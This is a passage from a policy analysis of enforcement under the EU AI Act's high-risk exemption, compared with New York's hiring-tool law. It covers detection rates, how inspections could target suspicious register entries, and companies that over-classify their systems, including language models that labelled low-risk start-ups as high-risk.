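The fine strongly deters the large provider, as long as the provider believes an authority would impose the maximum. It matters much less to the small provider, whose incentive depends mainly on the cost of compliance. That cost is a heavy burden for start-ups, because the median start-up in each risk class the institute studied had raised only about €1.4 million to €2.4 million in total.

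The result depends heavily on the 2021 cost estimate, which may be too high for a company that already has a quality management system. If compliance cost the small provider only €20,000, a wrong claim would pay only if the chance of detection were below about 5%. Making compliance cheaper, for example with free templates, could therefore reduce wrong claims more than raising the fine would.

In New York, p is close to zero. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single continuing violation could cost up to $547,500 a year. But the city had brought no enforcement actions by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). An employer that expected no inspection had little reason to worry about the maximum fine.

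### How many wrong claims inspectors would find

Suppose providers register 1,500 exempt systems, close to the Commission's estimate of how many companies could claim the exemption. Suppose also that 150 of the claims are wrong, and that an inspector who reads a provider's file recognises a wrong claim 70% of the time. Nobody has measured either of these last two figures.

If authorities picked 30 files at random each year, they would on average pick three with wrong claims and recognise two of them. A provider with a wrong claim would have a 1.4% chance of detection each year, or about 7% over five years. To reach the small provider's 38% in a single year, authorities would have to read more than 800 files. For the large provider, even 1.4% might be enough if it expects the maximum fine.

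Authorities could do better by reading the public register first and choosing suspicious entries to check. The next table compares the current entries with entries that also give the provider's reasons, as the 2024 text required. Its assumptions are that a reader would flag 40% of wrong claims and 20% of correct ones using the current entries, and 60% and 10% if the reasons were published.

| How authorities choose 30 files | Systems flagged | Wrong claims among the 30 | Wrong claims recognised |
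|---|---|---|---|
| At random | – | 3 | 2 |
| From the current register entries | 330 | 5 | 4 |
| From entries with published reasons | 225 | 12 | 8 |

On these assumptions, published reasons would let authorities recognise twice as many wrong claims without extra inspections. The gain would be greatest for honest mistakes, because a provider that believes ranking is a preparatory task may write that its software ranks candidates. A provider that wants to avoid the rules will leave the ranking out or not register at all.

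How well inspectors check each file matters as much as which files they choose. The New York agency found about 6% of the potential problems that it and the Comptroller's staff identified in total. If European inspectors did no better and checked 30 random files a year, they would recognise one wrong claim every five or six years.

### Honest error, unclear law and avoidance

A provider may wrongly claim the exemption because it misunderstands a clear rule, because the rule is unclear, or because it wants to avoid the rule. Authorities need to distinguish these cases because the remedies differ.

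Companies seem to misclassify their systems by honest mistake often enough to matter. The law firm Gowling WLG says that many organisations underestimate their exposure because they think only of regulated products and overlook the uses listed in Annex III. The practitioner study suggests that worked examples would help prevent such mistakes.

A company without a lawyer may also ask an AI assistant. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested five assistants built for regulatory work and three off-the-shelf systems on 110 questions about the Act. Only two of the specialised assistants consistently did better than the off-the-shelf systems. The questions covered the whole Act, so the test does not show how well the assistants would judge a claim under Article 6(3).

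Better examples won't help much where experts disagree about the rule itself. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (2026) complains that "material influence" is still vague in the Commission's draft. It also says businesses that combine AI agents from several suppliers will struggle to decide where one system ends and another begins. This criticism is fair because the Commission may treat such connected systems as one.

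The chamber is less persuasive when it proposes, as a solution, that tools supporting decisions under meaningful human oversight should generally fall outside the high-risk category. The Commission rightly rejects that reading in its draft.

The chamber also wants authorities to penalise only deliberate misrepresentation, so that a company that describes its system honestly can rely on its own assessment. This would protect a small company that made a reasonable mistake about an unclear rule. But it would also remove the fine for any provider whose documentation looked plausible. In the earlier calculation, the chance of detection needed to deter the large provider would rise from 1% to 14%. A company would also have less reason to examine its product closely, because a careful internal review might reveal a mistake that it could then no longer claim was honest. A better compromise might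 be to waive the fine only for providers that had published their reasons.

Deliberate avoidance is the hardest of the three to measure because companies have reason to hide it. The best evidence from New York comes from the auditors, who reported that clients withheld audits of software the law covered. In September 2023, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported finding published results from only five companies and described how others avoided the law. Some of that avoidance may have been lawful, for instance if an employer really did give the software's score less weight.

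### Pressure to classify too high

Some companies make the opposite mistake and treat a harmless system as high-risk. Unnecessary compliance wastes the client's money, but lawyers have a reason to recommend it because they may face a negligence claim if they wrongly approve an exemption. Buyers can add to the pressure, as when a bank asks for the full high-risk documentation because it does not want to judge a supplier's argument for an exemption.

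The language models in the German start-up study also erred towards the high-risk class, labelling 49 of the 270 low-risk start-ups as high-risk but none of the 142 high-risk start-ups as lower-risk. If those 49 companies had followed the labels, together they would have spent at least €10.6 million in the first year on requirements that did not apply to them, based on the 2021 cost estimate.

The study found no labels that were too low, but it probably missed some. The reviewers saw the models' labels before making their own decisions, and the study then used those decisions as the correct answers. If the reviewers accepted a label that was too low, the study counted it as correct.

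New York has examples of over-caution too. One employer published a bias audit along with a long statement that the law did not cover its software. Another told the researchers that it used hiring software elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. Columbia News Service reported that some employers had stopped using such tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Their applicants may have avoided a biased tool or lost one that was fairer than the recruiter who replaced it.

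The German chamber fears a similar effect in Europe, where small businesses may avoid useful systems because they associate the term "high-risk" with legal trouble. Clear examples of exempt products would reassure these businesses while reducing safety very little.

Over-classification by some companies does not make up for wrong exemptions by others, even if the two are equally common. Companies with lawyers, demanding customers and a reputation to protect are the most likely to be overcautious. Their extra paperwork does not help an applicant rejected by another company's unregistered ranking tool.
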